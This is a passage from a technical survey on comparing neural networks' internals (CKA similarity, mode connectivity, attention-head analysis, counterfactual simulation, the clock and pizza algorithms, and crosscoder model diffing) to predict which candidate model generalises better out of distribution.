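Another option is to compare the layers of a single model with each other. Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys*, using networks that estimate two properties of the universe from simulated maps. One network, trained on temperature maps, failed on maps from a different simulator. Its $R^2$ score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.99 to 0.16 for one property and from 0.98 to −10.61 for the other. On the new maps, CKA between its layers was unusually high, meaning the later layers changed the representation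 very little. A second network, trained on maps of matter density, kept its scores of 0.99 and 0.98 on the other simulator, and CKA between its layers stayed about the same.

This check needs new inputs but no labels. However, the evidence for it comes from only two cases, and the two networks used different kinds of map. The shift between simulators also seems to have been smaller for the second network.

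### Other influences on similarity scores

Two networks can have similar representations simply because the inputs are similar. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, added so much noise to an image classifier's weights that they were effectively random. In the first layer, two such networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original classifier and a copy fine-tuned on another set of images.

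Their remedy is to subtract the part of the similarity that the inputs explain:

$$dK = K - \hat\alpha K^0$$

Here $K$ contains the similarities between all pairs of inputs in a layer, $K^0$ contains the similarities between the raw inputs, and $\hat\alpha$ scales $K^0$ to leave the smallest remainder. After this correction, CKA fell to 0.43 for the scrambled networks and 0.72 for the other pair. But the correction barely helped to predict OOD accuracy. For 50 image classifiers tested on corrupted images, the average rank correlation rose from 0.139 to 0.145.

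Representational similarity scores also depend on how easy each feature is to learn. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that this can make the scores a poor guide to whether networks compute the same thing. In networks trained to output two features, the easier one tends to dominate the representation. A shortcut is often the easier feature, so two models could look alike because both represent the shortcut strongly, even if only one relies on it.

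A low similarity score is also hard to interpret. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that very similar representations almost always supported similar accuracy, but that representations with low similarity often did too. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found that models' representations of ImageNet photographs were more similar when the models disagreed on a photograph than when they agreed.

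The choice of similarity measure also matters. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) put 24 measures through six tests on image, language and graph models. For the test on shortcuts, they added an artificial feature to the training data that matched the right answer always, sometimes or only by chance, and trained five models at each level of agreement. A good measure should rate models from the same level as more similar than models from different levels. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation.

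For ResNet18, an image classifier, 17 of the 24 measures scored at least 0.97. For BERT on film reviews, CKA scored 0.38 and Procrustes distance 0.43, and even the best measures, which compare each input's nearest neighbours, reached only 0.64. All the scores come from test data in which the artificial feature was random, so a developer would need inputs in which the shortcut does not predict the right answer.

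No similarity measure did best throughout. Over all six tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models. In another test, Klabunde and colleagues compared models that differed only in their random seeds, and checked whether less similar models also differed more in ordinary test accuracy. For CKA, the correlation between dissimilarity and accuracy difference was 0.36 for ResNet18 and −0.06 for BERT.

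### Naming the difference

A single number can't tell a developer whether two models differ in something important. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, developed a method called RSVC that shows what the difference is:

1. Cut the images of one class into patches, run both models on them and record the activations $A$.
2. Split each model's activations into ten concepts, using the approximation $A \approx UW$. Each row of $W$ is a concept, meaning a pattern of activations, and $U$ gives the strength of each concept in each patch.
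3. Train a linear model to predict the strength of one model's concepts from the other model's activations.
4. Score each concept by the correlation between its predicted and actual strength. A score near zero suggests that the other model has no equivalent.
5. Show a person the patches where the concept is strongest and those where the prediction was too high or too low.

One test of RSVC compared two bird classifiers with the same accuracy, about 34%. In the first model's training data, a small pink square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one duck, the common eider. In the second's, it appeared on half the pictures of every species, so it didn't help tell them apart. RSVC found a concept in the first model that responded to pink squares, and its similarity score from the second model was about zero, while two other concepts had high scores. A person looking at the image patches for the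 pink-square concept could have spotted the shortcut without knowing about it beforehand.

A concept can be unique to one model without affecting its answers. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore replaced each concept's strength in one model with the strength predicted from the other, and checked whether the first model's output changed. For important concepts, the output changed more when the prediction was poor, but for unimportant ones it hardly changed.

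They also compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer of roughly equal accuracy. For pictures of barbells, ResNet-50 had a concept that responded to hands and arms lifting the bar. The transformer's activations predicted this concept poorly, with predictions that were too high for pictures of weight plates and gym equipment. It is less obvious here which model is more sensible, because hands are not part of a barbell but may help a model recognise one that is partly hidden. The experiments measured how concepts affected the models' decisions, but did not test whether choosing between models this way improves accuracy on new data.

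*Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) introduced a related method, RDX, which removes the structure that two representations share and shows what is left. It needs no training. It recovered differences that the researchers already knew about and found some that they didn't. Using it to help experts such as radiologists is still future work.

### Averaging two models' weights

The second approach compares models through their weights. Each possible setting of a network's weights has a loss, and together these losses form the *loss surface*. Training moves downhill on this surface, and two trained models are two low points. To see what lies between them, a developer can mix their weights:

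$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the models' weights, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. At $\alpha = 0.5$, every weight is the average of the two originals. If the loss does not rise along this path, the models have *linear mode connectivity*. If both models have a loss of 0.4 and the model with averaged weights has a loss of 0.9, the barrier between them is 0.5.

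In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) linked such barriers to how models solve the task. They count two models as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' answers unaffected. They showed that two models that lack linear connectivity use dissimilar mechanisms. They also found that a model can still rely on a shortcut after ordinary fine-tuning.

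Juneja and colleagues used this approach to find the two groups among the 100 BERT runs. They mixed the weights of each pair of models in steps of one tenth and measured the loss on 512 ordinary MNLI examples. They then computed the *convexity gap*, which is the highest barrier on any part of the path. If the losses along a path are 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, the ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never rises above that of the two models. But it rises by 0.2 between the two dips, so the convexity gap is 0.2.

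They then clustered the models by convexity gap, and did the same for 100 BERT models trained on QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates, and 48 trained on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is acceptable English. The OOD tests were HANS for MNLI, a version of PAWS for QQP, and sentences from linguistics papers not used in CoLA's training data for CoLA. The table gives accuracy for MNLI, the F1 score for QQP and the Matthews correlation for CoLA, and higher is better for all three.

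| Training task | ID score, larger cluster | ID score, smaller cluster | OOD score, larger cluster | OOD score, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The MNLI result is the most striking because the clusters differed by only half a point on familiar data but by 20 points on word-overlap pairs. The QQP clusters were much closer on new data. The smaller CoLA cluster was a single model, which had the best out-of-distribution score of the 48 models.

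### How much the clusters help

The clusters would help a developer only a little in choosing an MNLI model. The smaller cluster contained 12 of the 100 models, so ruling it out raises the expected accuracy on the word-overlap pairs by 12% of the 20.5-point gap between the clusters' averages, or about 2.5 points. Accuracy still varied widely within the larger cluster, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

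A developer would also have to know which cluster to rule out. Convexity gaps don't show this, because the gap between two models is the same in both directions. The smaller cluster even tended to do better on another part of HANS, the pairs about complete grammatical units. Juneja and colleagues suggest that these models aren't sensitive enough to grammar to use the shortcut those pairs test for.

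The clusters reduce the number of models to test. Testing one typical model from each MNLI cluster on ten labelled sentence pairs where the word-overlap rule fails would identify the better model about 88% of the time, assuming the models make errors independently and a coin toss settles ties.

Ordinary test scores contain some of the same information. On MNLI, the gap between the clusters' average in-distribution (ID) scores was 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster, and the gap on HANS was 1.9 times. On QQP, the gap was 7 times for the ID score and 2.4 times for the out-of-distribution (OOD) score. A developer who picked the model with the highest ID score would therefore probably have avoided the smaller cluster in both cases. Juneja and colleagues still think the MNLI clusters differ mainly in strategy, partly because lower overall quality doesn't easily explain why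 the smaller cluster did better on the other part of HANS.

Comparing every pair of 100 models took 114 GPU-hours. The straight-line distance between two models' weights takes less compute to calculate, and it also produced strong clusters that predicted accuracy on HANS. Models near the centre of a QQP cluster stayed there as training continued, so a developer who knows which cluster is worse might be able to stop an unpromising run early.

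### When connectivity reflects strategy

The clusters don't appear in every model. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but more pretraining, did much better on HANS. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among its fine-tuned copies, even though the barriers were about as high. The clusters also mostly disappeared in BERT when they trained the final classifier before the rest of the network. Training the classifier first probably made the runs more alike from the start.

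*Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) later compared adapters (small sets of extra weights) trained in English and in other languages. For natural language inference and question answering, the English adapter worked in the other languages, and there was no barrier between it and the adapters trained in those languages. For maths problems, the connection between the adapters broke down. The results support a link between connectivity and generalisation, but they come from training in different languages rather than retraining on the same data with a new seed.

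Barriers between models trained separately from scratch are the hardest to interpret. For example, one network might have a neuron for outline and another for colour, while a second network is a copy with the two neurons swapped. Both give the same answers, but if their weights are averaged, each neuron responds to a mixture of outline and colour. This creates a barrier between two models that use the same strategy. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), linear connections are common only when models share the early part of their training or when someone has first matched their neurons.

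*BUMP* (2026) describes how such matching has removed barriers between image classifiers trained from different starting points. It credits Theus and colleagues (2025) with first demonstrating this in transformers, using a wider range of symmetries than neuron order. Juneja and colleagues tried to match neurons within each of BERT's attention heads and found them already aligned, so neuron order probably doesn't explain their clusters. They could not rule out a rearrangement that their method missed, and their work predates the transformer demonstration.

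## Predicting behaviour on new data from internal mechanisms

Similarity scores and loss barriers can show that two models differ, but not which one to trust. Internal mechanisms could help with that choice if they indicate which rule a model will follow on unseen data. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) came closest to a clean test of this idea in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained hundreds of models that were almost perfect on in-distribution data but followed different rules on out-of-distribution data, then tried to predict each model's rule there from its internals on in-distribution data alone.

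### Counting or nesting

The models had to accept or reject sequences of brackets. Under the counting rule, a sequence is acceptable if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it opens. In the training data, every sequence satisfied both rules or neither.

| Sequence | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
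| `(())` | accept | accept | training data |
| `(()(` | reject | reject | training data |
| `())(` | accept | reject | new data only |

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers on 200,000 such sequences. They varied the number of layers (one to three), the number of attention heads, the random seed and the strength of weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out ID sequences. The OOD test had 1,000 sequences on which the rules disagree, and a model got a point for each one it rejected. A model that always applies the nesting rule would therefore score 100%, and one that only counts would score 0%.

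Sixty-six models scored exactly 0%, and 28 scored at least 90%. Changing only the initial weights or the order of the training data sometimes moved the score by more than 90 points.

Another 18 models, all with one layer and no weight decay, followed a third rule on the new sequences. They accepted any sequence that began with an opening bracket, which scored about 55%. This rule would be right only 75% of the time on in-distribution data, so the models must have been using something else there. Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from early in training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

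### Attention heads that track depth

An attention head is a part of a transformer that assigns a weight to each earlier position in the input and gathers information in proportion to those weights. Li and colleagues looked at the weights each head assigns at the end of the sequence, where the model gives its answer. They compared these with the *depth* at each position $j$:

$$d(j) = o(j) - c(j)$$

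Here $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to and including position $j$. For `())(`, the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0. A negative depth means a closing bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match, which breaks the nesting rule.

A head tracks depth on a sequence if some threshold on its weights separates all the negative-depth positions from all the others. For example, weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 on `())(` would qualify. A head counts as *hierarchical* if it tracks depth on at least 80% of the sequences that contain both kinds of position.

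Nearly all of these heads were one of two types. A *violation-detecting* head always gives more weight to the negative-depth positions. A *sign-matching* head does so only if the sequence ends at a negative depth, and otherwise gives more weight to the other positions. Of the models with a hierarchical head on ID data, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type and 8% both.

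### How well the heads predict the rule

No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the OOD sequences. But only 68% of the models that rejected most of these sequences had a hierarchical head, so checking for one would have missed the other 32%. The 96% is also partly due to how common nesting was. All 30 two-layer models with the strongest weight decay learned it, so any method that chose one of those would have picked a model that learned nesting.

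Li and colleagues therefore also tested predictions on held-out models. The table gives the AUC for ranking nesting models above models that follow another rule. The "attention statistics" are five simple measures that don't refer to depth, such as the largest weight. In the last column, the held-out models all share a combination of depth and weight decay that the predictor has not seen.

| Predictor | Random held-out models | Unseen combination of settings |
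|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head on ID data | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics on ID data | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For random held-out models, knowing a model's training settings was more useful than looking inside it. The last column is closer to what a developer faces when choosing among retrained copies. Training settings are almost useless there by design, because the 30 models in each group differ only in their seeds and number of heads, and the number of heads had no significant effect on the rule. The 0.73 is therefore best compared with 0.5, the score for guessing.

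Among models trained with the same settings, the presence of a hierarchical head still helped predict OOD accuracy. In every group of multi-layer models with scores both above and below 50%, the median OOD accuracy of models without a hierarchical head was no higher than the lower quartile for models with one.

Testing the models directly would work better. Suppose one model rejects 90% of the OOD sequences, as models that learned nesting typically do, and another only counts brackets. A single sequence such as `())(` would rank them correctly 95% of the time, if a coin toss decided the cases where both accept it. Some pairs would be harder to separate, because many three-layer models fell between the two rules. But a developer who knows enough to look for heads that track depth can also write a sequence on which the rules disagree. The attention statistics don't require that knowledge, but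 the predictor that uses them must be trained on other models whose OOD behaviour is already known.

### Models that form questions

The second population was 79 larger transformers, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters. Their task was to turn statements into questions, for example "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

In the training data, a model can turn a statement into a question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because the two are always the same word. They differ in the out-of-distribution sentence "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The correct question starts with "does", while a model that moves the first auxiliary starts with "doesn't". All 79 models were perfect on in-distribution data and differed essentially only in their random seeds.

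Li and colleagues looked for an attention head in the first three layers that, just before the question begins, puts more than 0.2 of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of in-distribution sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. About 76% of these mostly chose the correct auxiliary on out-of-distribution sentences, and 85% of all the models that did so had the head.

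By these percentages, about 53 of the 79 models (67%) mostly chose correctly. A developer who picked at random from the models with the head would raise the chance of getting a good one from 67% to 76%. Avoiding models without the head matters more, since only about 8 of those 20 were good. On held-out models, with a slightly different definition of the good group, the head predicted membership in that group with an AUC of 0.76.

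Results from the two- and three-layer bracket models and the question-forming models support the idea that a model's internals on in-distribution data can predict which rule it will follow on out-of-distribution data. The gain is moderate, even though the models were small and researchers knew both candidate rules. Li and colleagues expect the analysis to be harder in larger models, where each attention head plays a smaller role.

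### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

Li and colleagues tested whether a head that predicts the nesting rule also helps carry it out, as one would expect. They used *ablation*, which means disabling part of a model to see what changes. They made every head in a bracket model give equal weight to all earlier positions, which removes any tracking of depth. A transformer can in principle still match brackets with equal weights, so the ablation did not rule out nesting altogether.

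Disabling the heads together lowered accuracy, as expected, in models whose heads detected violations on the OOD sequences, but raised it in models whose heads were sign-matching on those sequences. The sign-matching heads predicted nesting about as well as the violation-detecting heads did, but they made the models worse at predicting it. Disabling one head at a time had the same effects, though weaker, as did replacing each head's weights with their average pattern.

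The definition of a sign-matching head suggests why. Every OOD sequence ends at depth zero, so the head gives more weight to positions that don't break the rule and less to those that do, which the model needs to detect. Li and colleagues suggest that such heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a mechanism that malfunctions on new data. The heads are probably not left over from early training, because weight decay tends to remove unused parts but made these heads more common.

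This reversal depends on classifying the heads by their OOD behaviour. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ID data became violation-detecting on OOD data. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their ID behaviour, ablating either type tended to lower OOD accuracy. A developer with only ID data therefore could not tell which sign-matching heads would reduce OOD accuracy.

Ablation on ID data would not have helped either. It lowered ID accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effects on ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.24. The correlation may be low partly because ID accuracy varied so little. Li and colleagues propose that the models have backup mechanisms that compensate for the ablation on familiar data but fail on unusual sequences. If so, an ablation that changes nothing on ID data is only weak evidence that the ablated mechanism doesn't matter.

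In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point and did not change ID accuracy. The heads predicted the rule without supporting or suppressing it. The suppression in the bracket models therefore shows that heads can predict a rule without causing the model to follow it, but not that predictive heads usually suppress the rule they predict.

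### Does an explanation have to be causal?

Researchers who study mechanisms usually ask for causal faithfulness. If they claim that a head implements a rule, changing the head should change how the model follows that rule. Li and colleagues argue instead that an explanation is good if it lets people predict what the model will do on unseen inputs. This fits the call by Lee, Liu and colleagues to treat interpretation as a form of evaluation. A hierarchical head can then be useful evidence of nesting without being part of its cause, just as a falling barometer is evidence of a storm.

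The opposing case comes from Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They distinguish three kinds of claim, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example:

- An *association* means that certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses.
- An *intervention* shows that changing those activations changes how often it refuses, on the prompts tested.
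- A *counterfactual* states that on one particular prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse.

Evidence for one kind of claim is not enough to support the next. Joshi and colleagues also point out that the same evidence usually fits several explanations. For example, activations may predict refusal because an earlier layer causes both the activations and the refusal. They want researchers to state which explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence and under what conditions a finding should hold on new data.

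By this standard, the link between hierarchical heads and nesting is an association across a population of models. It could fail in models trained differently, just as a shortcut can fail on data from another source. But the fall in AUC from 0.85 to 0.73 is not good evidence that it fails, because the random split also includes easy comparisons, such as between one-layer and two-layer models.

Prediction is the standard that matters for choosing a model, since the developer wants to know which candidate will do better, not how to edit it. A causal account would mainly provide a reason to expect the prediction to hold for untested models and data. But interventions don't automatically provide that reason. The ablation results on brackets were specific to the data, and Joshi and colleagues warn that an ablation can work on the test set while the mechanism it identifies fails elsewhere.

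### Causal variables as a sign of correct answers

The best evidence for causal features comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). The paper aims to predict whether each answer from a single language model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is correct.

One approach starts with a simple causal model of how to solve a task. In one task, a language model is given a text in which Anna and Ben were working at a school and Ben decided to give a book to someone, and it has to name the recipient. The causal model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the name that appears only once came first or second. Here that name came first, so the answer is Anna.

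The next step is to find where the language model stores this variable. Huang and colleagues do this with distributed alignment search, which looks for a set of directions in the activations that behaves like the variable. If they copy the activations along these directions from one prompt to another, the answer should change as the causal model predicts.

*Counterfactual simulation* then checks whether the language model still computes the variable properly on a new prompt:

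1. Run the language model on the new prompt and record the activations that store the variable.
2. Take $k$ other prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Copy the recorded activations into each of these runs.
4. Count how often the answer changes to what the causal model predicts.

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer}_i = \text{expected}_i\big]$$

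For example, if Carl and Dora are at work and Carl gives something away, the normal answer is Dora. Copying in "first" from the prompt about Anna and Ben should change the answer to Carl. If this works in nine out of ten prompts, the score is 0.9, and the original answer is probably correct.

*Value probing* needs less compute. It trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value, such as "first" or "second", from the same activations. The score is the classifier's confidence in the most likely value. A low score means the activations don't clearly match any value, which may indicate a wrong answer.

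The other four tasks were to judge whether a price lies within a range, to name a city's country, to answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and to follow an instruction to hide any knowledge of Harry Potter. For each task, Huang and colleagues changed the prompts in ways that should not affect how to solve it. The table shows one change per task, with AUCs for separating correct answers from wrong ones. "Confidence" is the best of four scores based on the model's output probabilities, and "ordinary probe" is a classifier trained to predict correctness from the activations at the last word of the prompt.

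| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, with Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Price range, in another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Country, with different example cities | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, with a distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, with a rephrased prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

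Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten out-of-distribution settings tested. The ordinary probe shows the risk of predicting without a causal account. On price ranges in the original currency, its AUC was 0.955, higher than the 0.907 for counterfactual simulation, but it fell to 0.627 when the currency symbol changed. The probe had relied on something in the activations that predicted correctness only as long as the prompts looked the same.

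The advantage of causal features depends on how one uses them. Value probing uses the same causal variables but was sometimes worse than plain confidence. Training an ordinary probe on the causal variable raised its AUC from 0.607 to 0.806 with Chinese names, but only from 0.627 to 0.693 with the new currency. Counterfactual simulation works best when someone specifies how to read the answer from the model's output. A version that just used the first few words scored 0.624 on the new currency, about the same as confidence.

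Huang and colleagues also found activations in early layers that had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right.

### From single answers to a choice of model

Counterfactual simulation compares one model's answers and does not rank different models. A developer could average each model's scores over unlabelled inputs from the new source and pick the model with the highest average, but Huang and colleagues did not test this. As with plausible explanations, a score that separates one model's right answers from its wrong ones may not show which model is better.

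The method would also miss failures like those in the bracket task. Suppose a developer assumes that a network solves the task by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets. This causal model would fit a counting network perfectly on ID data. On `())(`, the network would still compute both numbers correctly, so counterfactual simulation would rate its wrong answer as correct. The method can detect when a good mechanism stops working, but someone must already know that the mechanism is good.

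The two studies are compatible, because Li and colleagues compared different models, while Huang and colleagues compared different inputs to one model.

Two other proposals judge a whole model by its *circuits*, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) measures whether a model uses the same circuit across related subtasks. The reasoning is that a model with a different algorithm for each input length must fail beyond some length, because it can hold only a limited number of algorithms. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) proposes a score that ranks models on new data using only circuits found on the original data, which is closer to what a developer needs. It also proves that similarity measures based only on activations, such as CKA, can fail to distinguish models with robust circuits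 from those without.

### The clock and the pizza

Sometimes two strategies differ but there is no reason to prefer either. The best-known example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59 and described two algorithms that the networks learn.

Both start by placing the numbers around a circle. The *clock* algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs and reads off the result. The *pizza* algorithm finds the midpoint between the two inputs, which lies inside the circle, and works out which slice it falls in. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the scores that the two algorithms give a possible answer $c$ are

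$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $w$ determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. Both scores are highest for the correct answer, but the extra factor in the pizza algorithm shrinks to zero when the inputs are on opposite sides. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different.

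The networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. A pizza network restricted to one circle got only 32.8% of sums right, while the full network got 100%, as did clock networks. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs, so no new data exist on which either network could do worse.

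Zhong and colleagues used two measures to distinguish the algorithms. The first, how similarly the output responds to small changes in each input, was 99% for their example pizza network and 33% for their clock network. The second, which is higher when the score for the correct answer depends less on the distance between the inputs, was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. Networks with ordinary attention tended towards the clock algorithm, and networks forced to attend equally to both inputs tended towards the pizza algorithm.

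A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that both strategies are versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. In the exact form, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 can only be 10. The networks use a looser version, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer down to numbers that are close together on its own circle, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups have in common.

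In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock, as originally described, does not arise in normal training. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and found that the supposed clock and pizza designs had nearly the same internal geometry. Even the clock network published by Zhong and colleagues contained the disc-shaped pattern of midpoints that was meant to identify a pizza. Neither of the two original measures always separated the designs, although the one based on small input changes differed strongly between them on average. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes the clock and the pizza as distinct algorithms but notes the attempt to unify them.

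A rule of preferring clocks would therefore have relied on a disputed distinction and gained no accuracy. A developer can settle whether a difference between two bracket models matters by running both on `())(`, but modular addition has no such input. At most, a developer could hope for a clock to be somewhat more robust, since a pizza network's weaker scores for nearly opposite numbers might be the first to fail if someone compressed the network or added noise to it.

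## Model diffing: finding what one model has learned and another has not

Li and colleagues found the heads that track depth because they already knew that nesting was one of the two possible rules. A developer comparing two larger models often has no list of candidate rules. *Model diffing* compares the internals of two models to find what one has learned and the other has not, and the developer doesn't need to know in advance what to look for.

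The name "model diffing" comes from software, where programmers review a "diff" of the lines that changed instead of rereading the whole program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018. Reviewers who already trust a deployed model could concentrate on how its successor differs.

### How a crosscoder works

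A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, so most concepts are spread over several neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to separate them. It learns a large dictionary of *features*, each of which is a direction in the activations, and approximates the activations for any input by adding up a small number of these features. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the *crosscoder*, which learns one dictionary for two or more models at once:

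1. Run both models on the same text and record the activations of one layer in each, $a^A$ and $a^B$.
2. Use an encoder to turn the two sets of activations into a single list of feature strengths, most of which are zero.
3. Use a separate decoder for each model to reconstruct that model's activations from the shared list.
4. Train the encoder and decoders to make the reconstructions accurate while using few features.
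5. For each feature, compare how much it contributes to the two reconstructions.

In symbols, the strengths $f_i$ and the reconstruction for model $m$ are

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W^A a^A(x) + W^B a^B(x) + b\big)$$

$$\hat a^m(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^m + b^m$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $d_i^m$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ in model $m$. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \|a^m - \hat a^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\big(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\big)$$

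The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second makes every active feature costly. After training, the *relative decoder norm* compares the lengths of a feature's two decoder vectors:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

The table gives four invented features.

| Feature responds to | Length in A | Length in B | $R$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question marks | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | shared |
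| Requests to refuse | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | almost exclusive to A |
| Weather reports | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | exclusive to B |
| Sarcasm | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | in both, stronger in A |

The penalty adds the two lengths separately so that training does not favour shared features over exclusive ones. A shared feature with a length of 1 in each model adds 2 to the penalty, the same as two exclusive features with a length of 1 each. If the penalty used the length of the two vectors joined together, the shared feature would add only √2, or about 1.41. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that this kind of penalty does not produce exclusive features.

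Lindsey and colleagues first compared Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, with the base model it was fine-tuned from. Of one million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to each model. Some of those exclusive to the base model represented conversations that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But the researchers hand-picked these examples, and most of the exclusive features were not immediately interpretable. A few thousand shared features had decoder vectors that pointed in unrelated or opposite directions in the two models, possibly because the fine-tuned model uses those concepts differently.

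### What a model represents and what it relies on

A crosscoder compares what the models represent, which can differ from what they rely on. In the earlier example with four kinds of block, the shape model's activations had a strength of 3 for outline and 1 for colour, and the colour model's had the reverse. A feature for circles would have decoder lengths of 3 and 1, giving an $R$ of 0.75. A feature for red would have an $R$ of 0.25. The developer would learn which property each model represents more strongly, but neither feature would count as exclusive to one model.

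Every circle in the old pictures is red, so with only those pictures the crosscoder could learn a single feature for red circles instead of separate features for outline and colour. Suppose its decoder vectors are (3, 1) and (1, 3). These are equally long, so $R$ is 0.5 and the feature looks shared. Their directions differ, with a cosine similarity of 0.6, but comparing directions only makes sense if the neurons of the two models correspond, as they usually do in a model and its fine-tuned version.

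### Features wrongly labelled exclusive

Even when the concepts are separate, a crosscoder can label a shared concept as exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the penalty causes this error.

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a weak concept from one model's decoder. If a concept has strength $c$ in a model and the feature contributes $u$ to that model's reconstruction, the loss is $(c-u)^2 + \lambda u$. This is lowest at $u = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that number is negative. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the concept has a strength of 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. The feature then contributes 1.5 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, so it looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has the concept too.

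In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features, one for each model. If both features are active on the same inputs, the reconstruction and the penalty are the same as for a single shared feature, so training does not favor the single feature, even though it is the correct description. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, whose decoder vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

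They developed a check called *latent scaling*, which asks how well a chat-only feature explains each model's activations $h^m$:

$$\beta_j^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\|\beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^m(x)\big\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

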